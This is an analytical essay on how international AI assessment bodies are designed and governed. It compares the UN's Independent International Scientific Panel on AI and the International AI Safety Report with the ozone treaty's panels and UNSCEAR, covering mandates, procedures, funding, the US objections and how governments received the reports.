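In 2012 the parties adopted new conflict-of-interest rules, noting that the climate panel had already set up a committee on the subject. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from a government, company or campaign group. Current government representatives may not join the technology panel. Every member must declare relevant interests each year and report any change within 30 days. Relevant interests include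 jobs, consultancies, shares, patents and significant advice to a government on how it carries out the treaty. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest, but there should be a balance of perspectives and affiliations among members.

The rule on trade secrets is particularly relevant to AI. A member may withhold confidential commercial information, but must say so and then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. This protects the report from hidden interests, but the panel may lose a member's expertise on topics where that person knows something others do not.

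Enforcement looks weaker than disclosure. If consultation and mediation fail, a member's own colleagues on the technology panel decide whether to exclude them from an area of work, and exclusion requires a three-quarters majority of the panel. Morse and colleagues proposed a stricter arrangement for an AI panel. Its main expert committee would have no direct ties to industry or government, while each working group of 15 to 20 people could include up to three experts with industry ties.

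### Whether the design explains the influence

In *Assessment Panels*, officials call these panels "the pillars of the ozone protection regime" and credit them with helping to make the treaty a success. But governments signed the treaty in 1987, before the panels existed, so the panels cannot explain why governments first agreed to control these chemicals. They may well have helped governments to go further. The original treaty required only a halving of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and the parties later agreed to phase them out and to control many other substances.

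Other factors made it easier to go further. A fairly small number of chemical companies produced most of the CFCs, and some could expect to sell the replacements. Substitutes for many uses became available at a tolerable cost, though some of these substitutes were harmful. *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (du Toit, 2024) explains that the treaty itself drove up the use of hydrofluorocarbons, many of which are potent greenhouse gases. The parties eventually had to control those as well. The science was also narrow enough for a government to say what it wanted to know.

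The fourth rival explanation is that governments already had a treaty through which to act on the findings. This is hard to separate from the panels' design, because Article 6, which obliges governments to review their own controls through the panels, is part of that design.

UNSCEAR, the radiation panel, provides a partial check on the ozone case. Like the ozone panels, it leaves the text to scientists and has a narrow subject, but it has no cheap substitute to point to. It has still had influence, through the agencies that write safety standards. Both systems also have a user with a regular task that requires the findings. The Global Biodiversity Assessment had no such user and was largely ignored. Three cases cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that expert sign-off is compatible with influence and does not produce it.

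AI clearly meets only one of the conditions that helped, a small number of producers. That strengthens the case for hearing from people inside the companies, under disclosure rules like those of the technology panel. But AI companies are harder to regulate than the makers of CFCs, who could switch to selling a different chemical, because an AI company has no obvious substitute for a more capable model. And once a developer has released a model for download, anyone with enough computing power can run it, while making a refrigerant takes a factory.

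The science of AI is broad and changes quickly. UNSCEAR took four years to approve its evaluation of public exposure and another year to publish it. At the rate the UN panel reports, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would double at least eight times in those five years. Pouget and colleagues consider UNSCEAR a poor model for AI partly for this reason. They also point out that UNSCEAR avoids the economic benefits of nuclear technology and has only 31 member countries, whereas AI involves economic and security interests and concerns every country.

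AI has no treaty under which governments would use a panel's findings. Like UNSCEAR, the UN panel answers to the General Assembly, but the Global Dialogue has no duty to act on the panel's reports. Governments could make up for some of this without a treaty by putting a specific question to an AI panel, naming the body that will use the answer and setting a deadline of a year or less, as the ozone parties do with their task forces. This would work best for questions on which somebody already has to make a decision.

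### How these panels fail

Governments have little reason to defend a panel that doesn't need their consent. They can note its report and carry on as before. In 2018, for instance, a committee of the General Assembly adopted its resolution on atomic radiation as a whole without a vote, according to the UN General Assembly's *Effects of atomic radiation*. Adoption without a vote may mean that governments accept the findings, or that they don't expect to have to act on them. A safety standard or funding decision that relies on a particular finding is a better sign of influence.

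UNSCEAR has also been short of money for decades. Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002) reported that the committee's budget had fallen by roughly half in ten years and that it had cancelled its annual meeting. A few years later, according to the United Nations, the committee warned that relying on a single professional in its secretariat left it "seriously vulnerable". In the 2013 debate on Fukushima, Venezuela's delegate, speaking for the South American trade bloc Mercosur, praised the committee's five decades of independent research and said it still lacked stable funding.

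The Assembly approved a larger budget and two new posts for 2024, but the UN was running out of cash, and UNSCEAR received only 60% of its non-staff allocation. Sixteen member states paid for their own delegates to attend that year's session. Three evaluations due to begin between 2020 and 2024 had not started.

OIOS found that four of the eight posts in the secretariat were vacant in March 2026, partly because of a hiring freeze across the UN Secretariat. The voluntary fund had shrunk to $3,651. Four evaluations had run up to two years late, and UNSCEAR postponed the session planned for May 2026, so it could not approve timelines for new evaluations. The committee had also complained to the Assembly in 2025 that the UN Environment Programme, which has hosted its secretariat since 1976, was beginning to treat it as a contributor to the programme's own work. OIOS traced part of the trouble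 to the lack of a clear agreement on who was responsible for what, and recommended that the two sides write one.

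## Housing the assessment in the United Nations

The General Assembly, which receives the radiation committee's reports, is also the parent body of the UN panel on AI. All 193 UN member states have one vote each in the Assembly, so no other host could include more countries. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate from late 2027, but it has no say over what the panel writes.

### What resolution 79/325 provides for

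The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) establishes a panel of 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They may add thematic briefs when they see a need. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. They can also form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

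The resolution does not require outside scientists or governments to review a draft. Governments cannot edit the panel's work, but up to twice a year the panel's co-chairs update the full Assembly and "hear views". The Global Dialogue, which receives the annual report, meets for at most two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. Companies, researchers and campaign groups attend alongside governments, and the meeting's two co-chairs write a summary of the discussion.

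In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments still have some control over the panel. They appoint its members, decide whether its mandate continues and supply much of its funding, since the resolution gives the secretariat only "existing resources" and invites voluntary contributions.

### What governments bargained over

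Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiation. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, a former researcher for the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, called it "arduous" in Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*.

The main dispute was over how much influence governments should have on the panel. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted what he calls a "tenuous link" that would let governments guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed much more easily that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

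*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a proposal from the University of Oxford, offered a compromise, with a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts. The adopted text has no such council. A council could have settled the rules of procedure, which governments ended up leaving open, but it could also have harmed the panel's work without changing any report. The climate panel is now deadlocked over its schedule and budget, which a council giving administrative guidance would presumably handle too. The richer countries therefore had reason to fear a council, but their success in keeping it out left nobody outside the panel with a regular part in running it.

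The table shows what else changed across the 2025 drafts of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, from the second revision through the third and fourth to the text the Assembly adopted.

| Issue | Second revision | Third revision | Fourth revision | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' conflicts of interest | Encourages disclosure | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure | Requires disclosure |
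| Nominations by member states | "Due consideration", alongside other nominations | Same | No mention | "Due consideration"; no mention of other nominations |
| Limit on similar members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Exchanges with the Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Military AI | Appears only in a description of the Global Digital Compact | Resolution "focuses on" non-military AI | Panel's own activities limited to non-military AI | Same |
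| What the dialogues lead to | A chapter on AI in the Compact's review | An Assembly resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |
| Review of the panel in the Assembly's 82nd session | "Shall" happen | "May" happen | "May" happen | "May" happen |

The drafts do not show which governments asked for each change, but some of the trades are fairly easy to guess. Nominations by member states disappeared from the fourth revision and returned in the final text, so the developing countries seem to have won back part of what they wanted. The panel gained firmer rules on disclosure and a second yearly exchange with governments. The drafts changed most on what the dialogues should produce. Some governments evidently wanted the dialogues to end in a negotiated text, and the consultations seem to be what remained after others refused.

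An earlier draft, dated 19 March 2025 and quoted in the Oxford proposal, would have required the panel to assess AI's "capabilities" as well, through "timely and adaptive outputs". Neither phrase appears in the second revision. Losing "capabilities" made little difference, since assessing a system's risks requires describing what it can do, and the panel has reported on capabilities anyway. "Timely and adaptive outputs" would have provided for something more flexible than an annual summary, a purpose that thematic briefs now have to serve.

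The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said this bloc of developing countries had shown "considerable flexibility". He warned others not to think it had given up its core priorities, such as help in building expertise. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

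### The missing rules of procedure

Governments could not agree on how the AI panel should work, so they adopted a resolution that Oweke calls vague, "out of political expediency". The panel has to write its own rules and then apply them to itself, whereas in the climate and biodiversity panels the plenary writes the rules.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Britain's delegate urged them to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish what they agreed, according to the UN's meeting summary.

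Ten months later, the panel does not appear to have published any rules of procedure. Its FAQ covers disclosure of interests, working groups and the role of the secretariat, but not how members choose evidence, review drafts or settle disagreements. The panel must have some working arrangements, since 40 people managed to divide a report among themselves. Publishing them would take almost no work, but until that happens outsiders cannot check the panel's conduct against them. This matters more here than it would in the climate panel, where governments and outside experts read the drafts.

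### The vote on the members

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed two members of a UN inspection unit, one of them American, without a vote. For the AI panel, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the whole list of 40. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, but delegations miss votes for many reasons, so this is weak evidence of what those governments thought.

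The United States had let the resolution itself pass six months earlier. It could have objected, since at the same meeting it asked for a recorded vote on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. By February it was calling the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that her country would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained of the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members.

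The argument about authority does not fit the panel well. The panel may not even recommend a policy, so no one cedes authority over AI to it. Lovelace's complaint about selection is stronger, since the Secretary-General gave the Assembly one finished list to accept or reject. Ukraine had a narrower objection to the same list. It supported the panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

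Those who voted in favour wanted different things from the panel. The European Union, joined by 15 other countries including Canada, Australia and South Korea, asked the panel's members to uphold scientific excellence and independence. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions) as a "core issue". The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) went further, asking for "impartial and evidence-based advice" aimed at securing fair access to AI. Advice aimed at an agreed goal does not quite fit the resolution, and a panel that gave it would be taking a position on the purpose of AI policy. These differences could cause problems for the panel for longer than the American vote, because they divide the governments that intend to use its work.

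### What legitimacy the panel has without the United States

The United States accounts for 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%, according to estimates that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites in its preliminary report. Rejection by the leading AI power is a more serious problem for an AI panel than the absence of the world's second-largest emitter is for a climate panel.

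The UN design at least limits what a hostile government can do. The General Assembly can decide by vote, whereas the climate panel's plenary needs consensus. The Assembly voted in February, and the American objection caused no delay. Governments do not approve the UN panel's reports, so the United States cannot weaken their wording. Two American scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, serve on the panel as individuals, and all members can read published American research without permission. Panel members are less likely to see unpublished results from the American government's tests of new models.

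How much the US rejection matters also depends on what a government wants the assessment for. The panel reports that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has rendered "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry in the region can act on that finding whatever the US thinks of the UN. But the US government would have to enforce most limits on the most powerful models, because most of the firms that build them are American. Cash and colleagues found that each audience judges legitimacy for itself. Countries that use AI systems they cannot inspect are the most likely to accept the panel as legitimate, while the US government, which is best placed to change how firms build those systems, is the least likely.

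A better-designed UN panel would probably not have won the United States over. Reaching Critical Will's *US Mission to the UN takes aim at human rights* lists among the American positions at the UN that no international body can impose "global governance regimes" that constrain AI. This is an objection to the UN's role, so new rules of procedure would not answer it. Lovelace said that the United States would rather work with "like-minded nations". The complaint about transparency is still worth answering, since Britain, a US ally that welcomed the panel, asked for something similar.

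### How the panel made its preliminary report

The panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online in the four months between its first meeting and the report's publication on 1 July. According to an automatic UN transcript of the launch, Ressa said that the members had written the text in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May. The panel describes the report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, which suggests that most of that consultation was still to come.

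The UN's website provides the full *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI only in English and French, though the executive summary is available in all six official UN languages. This is unfortunate, given the panel's finding that AI works much better in English and a handful of other languages than in the rest.

Governments had a chance to comment when the co-chairs met the Assembly on 19 June, 12 days before publication. Bengio later said that delegates had asked many questions about the concentration of power and the gap between countries with and without advanced AI. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), asked for "strict adherence" to the mandate and for equal attention to AI's opportunities. The panel defines balance differently, promising to weigh the data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism",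 which need not mean giving benefits and dangers equal space. India's request came too late to have much effect on this report, but it may influence the next.

The panel states that its report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. At the launch, Ressa described a stricter standard, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on" and saying that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. Under a broad consensus, a finding can survive the objections of one or two members, while a minimum that everyone accepts gives each of the 40 members a veto. The report gives no threshold for agreement, so readers cannot tell which rule the members followed. If they followed the stricter one, the report probably understates some risks and some benefits.

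Several journalists at the launch asked why the panel had made no recommendations. One noted that the US government had recently taken two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, out of use and had restored access only the night before. He asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine such models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. He cited the wrangling over the climate panel's summaries as a reason to keep science and policy apart.

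A reporter from AFP, the French news agency, objected that the climate panel had spent decades explaining the science and that this had not worked. Bengio answered that scientists, including himself and Ressa, could campaign outside the panel. That division of roles is coherent but hard for an audience to follow. During the same briefing, Ressa had to explain that she was speaking "not as a panel chair".

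### What the report covers and what it leaves out

The report has chapters on AI science, uses in fields such as health and farming, the economy, security and the environment, human rights and democracy, personal wellbeing and child safety, and governance. The panel may cover every kind of non-military AI, but its members chose to focus mainly on general-purpose systems, so the report's subject is close to the Safety Report's.

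Besides the uncertainty about jobs, the panel lists six areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- Productivity: nobody knows whether time saved on single tasks will add up to growth across whole economies.
- Biological and chemical misuse: AI is lowering the expertise that an attacker needs, but the real extent of the danger remains poorly understood.
- Environment: developers do not measure or report energy use, water use and waste in a standard way.
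- Supply chains: the full effects of mining, chip-making, data work and disposal need further study.
- Governance: the panel counted more than 40 types of instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found little evidence on how well they work.
- People and societies: studies capture moments of AI use rather than its cumulative effects.

The gap on governance is the most awkward because the panel exists to inform policy. A minister who accepts all the panel's findings on risk still learns little about which remedies work. The panel has named the effectiveness of governance instruments as a possible subject for a thematic brief, which would probably be more useful to governments than another survey of risks.

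The panel also left out military AI, including lethal autonomous weapons, because the resolution forbids it to deal with them. It interprets the ban broadly and also excludes chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". Governments tightened this limit over successive drafts, and countries that are building such weapons might not have agreed without it.

The panel may not assess military uses of AI, but these are hard to separate from civilian ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank, a criminal or an army, and the panel may assess only the first two uses. The limit also restricts what the panel can say about power, one of its central themes. At the launch, Bengio said that faster progress could widen the gap between countries in both "economic power" and "military power". The panel can study the economic part of that claim but not the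 military part, which many governments may consider more urgent. Few governments would publish much about their military systems even if the ban were lifted, but the panel could then use the public research that exists.

### How critics received the report

The most detailed criticism concerned the panel's independence rather than its findings. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) objected that the panel had not explained how it reached conclusions when members disagreed. They wanted it to print competing views and state its confidence in each finding, instead of presenting a broad consensus that obscured disagreement. This objection seems right, because the panel reports disputes among other researchers, such as the conflicting studies of jobs, but does not show where its own members disagreed. Virginia Dignum had served on the advisory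 body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not reflect hostility to the idea.

Some of their other complaints are weaker. They found it unclear whether governments could filter the panel's text, but the FAQ and the report's disclaimer both rule that out. They also faulted the panel for relying on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" while warning that developers test their own systems. Their example was the estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, but that estimate comes from METR, which does not develop the models it measures. Their broader point still holds, because the panel did not explain how it allowed for the source of each piece of evidence. Nor did it explain why it gave more space to advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of systems already in use.

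Tucker and colleagues also thought the panel had undervalued existing laws, such as the EU's AI Act and China's rules on algorithms. They argued that if the panel presented existing governance as unfit for the newest models, it might push governments towards improvised measures like the 18-day American suspension of Anthropic's models.

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, attacked the panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design and train them. Compared with earlier OECD and EU definitions, he saw a drift away from human responsibility, which he expected governments to copy into policy. He acknowledged that elsewhere the panel blames harm chiefly on "design and deployment decisions". The report also names the few countries and the kind of firms that control the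 technology, so a reader who reads past the definition will not conclude that AI has no makers. But people do quote definitions without the rest of the report, and adding the developers would take only a few words.

In a journalistic investigation in September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assesses.

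### What the Global Dialogue did with the report

Governments had five days to read the report before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. About 1,500 people were due to take part, according to National Business Daily (2026), a Chinese newspaper. The programme had four themes: AI's opportunities and effects, capacity-building, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and human oversight.

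The Dialogue is a place to discuss cooperation and exchange experience, and its formal product is a summary by its co-chairs. Ressa had told journalists that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", but that did not happen, and the resolution gave no reason to expect it. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported general calls for adaptive rules, a narrower digital divide and a move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The panel presented its findings, and Xinhua's Chinese-language report by Wang and Chen (2026) described them as an important reference for the discussions. Neither report mentions a decision based on a particular finding. The first session therefore gives little evidence that the panel had influence, although two days of speeches within a week of publication were unlikely to show much.

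Song Haitao, one of the panel's two Chinese members, spoke in Geneva about management, governance and reliability. According to Wang and Chen, he said that developing countries lacked the capacity to assess systems, audit their safety and set standards, and that China was systematically helping to build this capacity through the UN. His point about developing countries matches the panel's findings, but his remark about China praises his own government, which is hard to reconcile with serving in a personal capacity. Xinhua, China's state news agency, may have chosen to report the remark because of that praise, so it is weak evidence of bias. Critics who suspect the panel of serving governments can still easily quote such remarks, and a published code of conduct for members speaking on the panel's behalf would help.

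### The decisions due in 2027

The panel may issue more thematic briefs before the second Dialogue in May 2027, when its next annual report is due. Its list of possible subjects includes the environment, child safety, the courts and financial markets.

The coming report will also be the first that the members have had a full year to prepare. Before the panel began work, Fournier-Tombs argued that it needed a method it could repeat each year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether policies were reducing risk. She suggested that national bodies could eventually assess risks in their own countries and send the results to the panel. UNSCEAR has had difficulty getting data from governments, so expectations for this arrangement should be modest.

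The panel has offered to take on "new tasks as set by Member States". The resolution doesn't say how to set them, but governments could use one of the yearly exchanges in the Assembly to ask the panel a specific question, much as the parties to the ozone treaty do.

After the second Dialogue, its co-chairs are to consult governments on priorities for governing AI internationally. The results will go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may decide at that review whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. The current members serve until 11 February 2029, so the Assembly could end or rewrite the panel's mandate well before they finish.

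By then, governments will have only one preliminary report, one full report and a few briefs to judge by. The timing also weakens the panel's independence, because its members will write their first full report knowing that the governments they are informing may soon vote on the panel's future. That can make them cautious even if no delegate edits the text. The panel's best protection is the February vote, in which 117 governments backed it over American objections. It will have to keep most of them satisfied, including those that want more about development and those that want stricter science.

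## Attaching the assessment to the AI summits

The Safety Report continues because the British government keeps running it. It was set up without a resolution, and no assembly can vote to end it. Its deadlines and much of its audience come from the AI summits, which are meetings between political leaders, officials and technology companies, held first at Bletchley Park and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

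### A summit mandate and a British sponsor

By the British government's count, 30 nations agreed at Bletchley Park to develop an "international, independent, and inclusive" report on the most advanced AI. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain commissioned the report from Bengio and placed the secretariat in its own AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It also agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a suitable long-term international home for it.

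That promise has no end date, but it covers only the secretariat. The same statement confirmed Bengio as chair only for 2025, although he stayed on to complete the February 2026 edition. His office's press release for that edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), still named the British government as the commissioner and the British institute as the secretariat's host.

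Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list nine secretariat staff at the British institute and five at Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal that Bengio advises. The Crown owns the report's copyright, and enquiries go to an address at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That department's chief scientific adviser, Chris Johnson, was Britain's nominee on the advisory panel in July 2025. So one government chose the chair, supplies most of the staff and comments on the drafts. The main protection against British control is a rule that gives the chair the final say.

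### From outline to publication

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the summit report's interim and first full editions. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the final wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with one nominee from each nation at the Bletchley summit and one from the UN, meets at least twice while the writers work and comments on their drafts. The OECD later gained a seat. The procedures required a review before any further report, but the 2026 edition describes much the same division of authority.

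Two advisers helped the chair plan the 2026 edition from February to July 2025. The writing team had more than 30 members, under two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read early drafts on their own subjects. The team then combined the drafts and sent them to the advisory panel, to 24 senior advisers such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

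Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed the 2026 edition. They can correct mistakes about their own systems that no outsider would notice, but they can also press for more favourable wording. The report names the companies but does not describe what they asked for, so outsiders cannot trace the effect of each comment the way researchers have for the climate panel.

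Thirty civil society organisations also took part in the review. At least five, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Carnegie Endowment, employed members of the writing team. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the review less independent than it appears from the long list of names.

Under the report's procedures, the governments' nominees comment and the chair decides. British officials also collate the panel's comments, coordinate the resulting edits and advise the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers, which gives them some influence over emphasis even if they never overrule a writer. Two public statements about the governments' role don't fit these procedures. When the panel was launched in 2024, Bengio told the UK government's press office that the countries behind the Bletchley Declaration would "all have a hand in its writing".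 A year later, the UK government stated that there had been no government or industry influence over the content.

Advisers who still disagree with a near-final draft can ask for their view to appear in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's adviser did this in the interim edition, objecting to its tone. Readers could judge the objection for themselves, and it did not delay the report. At the climate panel, the same complaint could have held up the whole summary.

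A government adviser can fairly object to a report's tone, because a text can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead a minister about how bad things are. Footnotes are least useful for this kind of objection, because a footnote can give the alternative to a disputed number but can't change the tone of the text.

### How the editions differ

The interim edition, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* by Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, credited 75 experts. The first full edition had 96 experts and ran to 298 pages, according to GRIP's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, involved more people but is shorter, at 220 pages with 1,451 references.

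| Edition | Presented at | Experts | Nominated advisers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Seoul | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Safety of advanced AI |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Paris | 96 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | New Delhi | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |

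The biggest change is in the last column. The 2026 edition covers misuse (such as cyberattacks and biological weapons), malfunctions (including loss of control), and effects on jobs and human autonomy. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the report because careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and because a narrower report complements the UN panel. However, they were leaving these subjects to a panel that had not yet met. The edition came out on 3 February, nine days before the General Assembly appointed the panel's members.

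The decision also shows how much power the chair has. Unlike the climate panel, the Safety Report's team did not have to negotiate an outline with governments, so it could drop four subjects within one planning phase after consulting widely. This kept the report shorter and more distinctive, but a government that worries mainly about biased software in its welfare offices now gets less from it and had no vote on the change.

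The second edition also added specific scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, based on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies expert predictions. The scenarios are meant to help policymakers see the range of possible outcomes, which a summary of past studies does badly. The same secretariat supports short "key updates" between editions, such as the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*.

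Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, each wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. Vaishnaw called "fair access to compute and data" essential, along with responsible openness of AI models. Those are policy positions, although the report itself makes no policy recommendations. Forewords are a fairly low-risk way to give a summit host a stake in the document, because readers are unlikely to mistake a signed foreword for a finding.

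### The United States and the 2026 edition

The US government commented on earlier drafts of the second full edition but declined to back the final version, as Bengio confirmed. In July 2025 the UK government's panel list for the *International AI Safety Report* still included Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. The list in the 2026 edition has the same countries except the United States. The US government has given no public reason, so it is unclear whether it disliked the content or was leaving international projects, as it did with several others that winter.

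The practical loss was small. Governments do not formally sign the Safety Report, which carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government backs the report by having a nominee on the panel and letting the country's name appear. The edition came out on time, writers from Stanford, Princeton, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on it, and the largest American AI companies reviewed it.

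Moving an assessment out of the UN does not guarantee American support, at least under the present administration. When the United States opposed the UN panel a week later, it said it preferred like-minded partners. Yet it had kept its name off the Safety Report, which came from one of its closest allies and had no UN body in charge. China's seat on the advisory panel may have counted against the report, though China had been on the panel in 2025 as well.

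### What the summits give the report

Speed is the clearest advantage. Britain had an interim edition of the Safety Report ready six months after commissioning it. The UN took 22 months to go from a recommendation for a scientific panel to the panel's preliminary report. Britain did not have to negotiate the Safety Report's terms among 193 countries, settle how regions would share the seats or wait for a vote.

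A summit also gives the project a deadline it cannot move. The interim edition and the first two full editions each came out in the weeks before a summit. Under the project's procedures, the first full edition was due in the last quarter of 2024, and it slipped only to late January, ahead of the Paris meeting in February. A body that sets its own deadlines, or whose members must agree on them, has less reason to finish. The climate panel, for example, still has no agreed schedule.

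Ministers and heads of government attend the summits, and the advisers are supposed to share and promote the findings at home, which some do. Antonio Krüger, Germany's nominee and the head of its national AI research centre, used the 2026 edition to argue that the country needs its own AI safety institute, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*. He was using the report to support his own case, but a government is more likely to listen to somebody it nominated. Advisers can promote the findings without having approved the text.

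### What the summits withhold

The Safety Report still draws its advisers from the countries invited to one meeting in 2023. The procedures called for a review of the panel's membership after each summit, but by February 2026 the United States was the only country to have joined or left. Africa has three nominees, from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and Latin America has three, from Brazil, Chile and Mexico. More than 160 UN member states have none. Many more countries took part in the Paris and New Delhi summits, so the panel no longer reflects participation in the summits.

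Translation makes up for a little of this. The British government published the executive summary of the 2025 edition in all six official UN languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish). Officials in countries without an adviser can read the findings, but they had no chance to ask for the report to cover other questions.

The summits do not provide a budget or a legal mandate either. Summit declarations are not binding, and each host sets its own agenda. Before the Paris summit, *The AI Summit Series*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), noted that there were no public plans to continue the series, so an assessment due every year depended on meetings that might not take place.

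### How the agenda moved away from safety

Each summit's host can choose the agenda, and this has mattered more to the report than any of its own rules. The Bletchley Park summit was about the safety of the most advanced AI systems. The Seoul summit, which Britain helped to organise, also covered their potential benefits. Its most concrete result was that leading AI companies from several regions, including China and the Middle East, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to present them at the Paris summit.

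According to Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*, whose author sat on the summit's steering committee, the French government then deliberately shifted the focus from safety to open innovation, sustainability and inclusion. The summit's five themes were public interest, the future of work, trust and security, global governance and innovation. Thousands of people came to the events around it.

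The first full edition of the Safety Report, the result of a year's work on risk, was presented to this meeting, whose host wanted to talk about opportunity. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security institute RUSI, accused the summit of "boosterism". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, according to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*. Britain did so despite having paid for staff to prepare the summit's main scientific document.

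The "AI Impact Summit" was held in New Delhi in February 2026. In his foreword to the report, Vaishnaw accepts that safety and security remain critical priorities and ties them, for India and other developing countries, to inclusion and strong institutions. This was a warmer reception than the report had from Washington. He also presents AI safety as part of development policy. The summits were by then getting broader, while the report had just narrowed to risks at the frontier.

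It is hard to find a summit decision that depended on one of the report's findings. The companies made their promises in Seoul in the same month that the interim edition appeared, so the negotiations must have been well under way before anyone could read it. The summits have more clearly influenced the report. The 2026 edition records that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such efforts to manage risk remain voluntary. The summits have no staff to check whether participants keep their commitments, and the report now does some of this checking, although nobody set it up to do so. This may be its most useful contribution to the series.

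### Proposals for a permanent secretariat

In January 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, proposed to make the series less dependent on each host. They considered three kinds of secretariat:

- A light arrangement, in which the host runs everything with a small working group.
- A semi-permanent core team that stays from one summit to the next while each host adds its own people.
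- A formal secretariat, independent of the host and housed in an international organisation.

They recommended the core team because a full secretariat would be expensive and, they feared, would weaken what had made the summits work. Presidents and prime ministers put effort into a meeting they can shape to their own interests, and fixed rules would leave them less to shape. Early hosts had also known a good deal about advanced AI, but later hosts might not.

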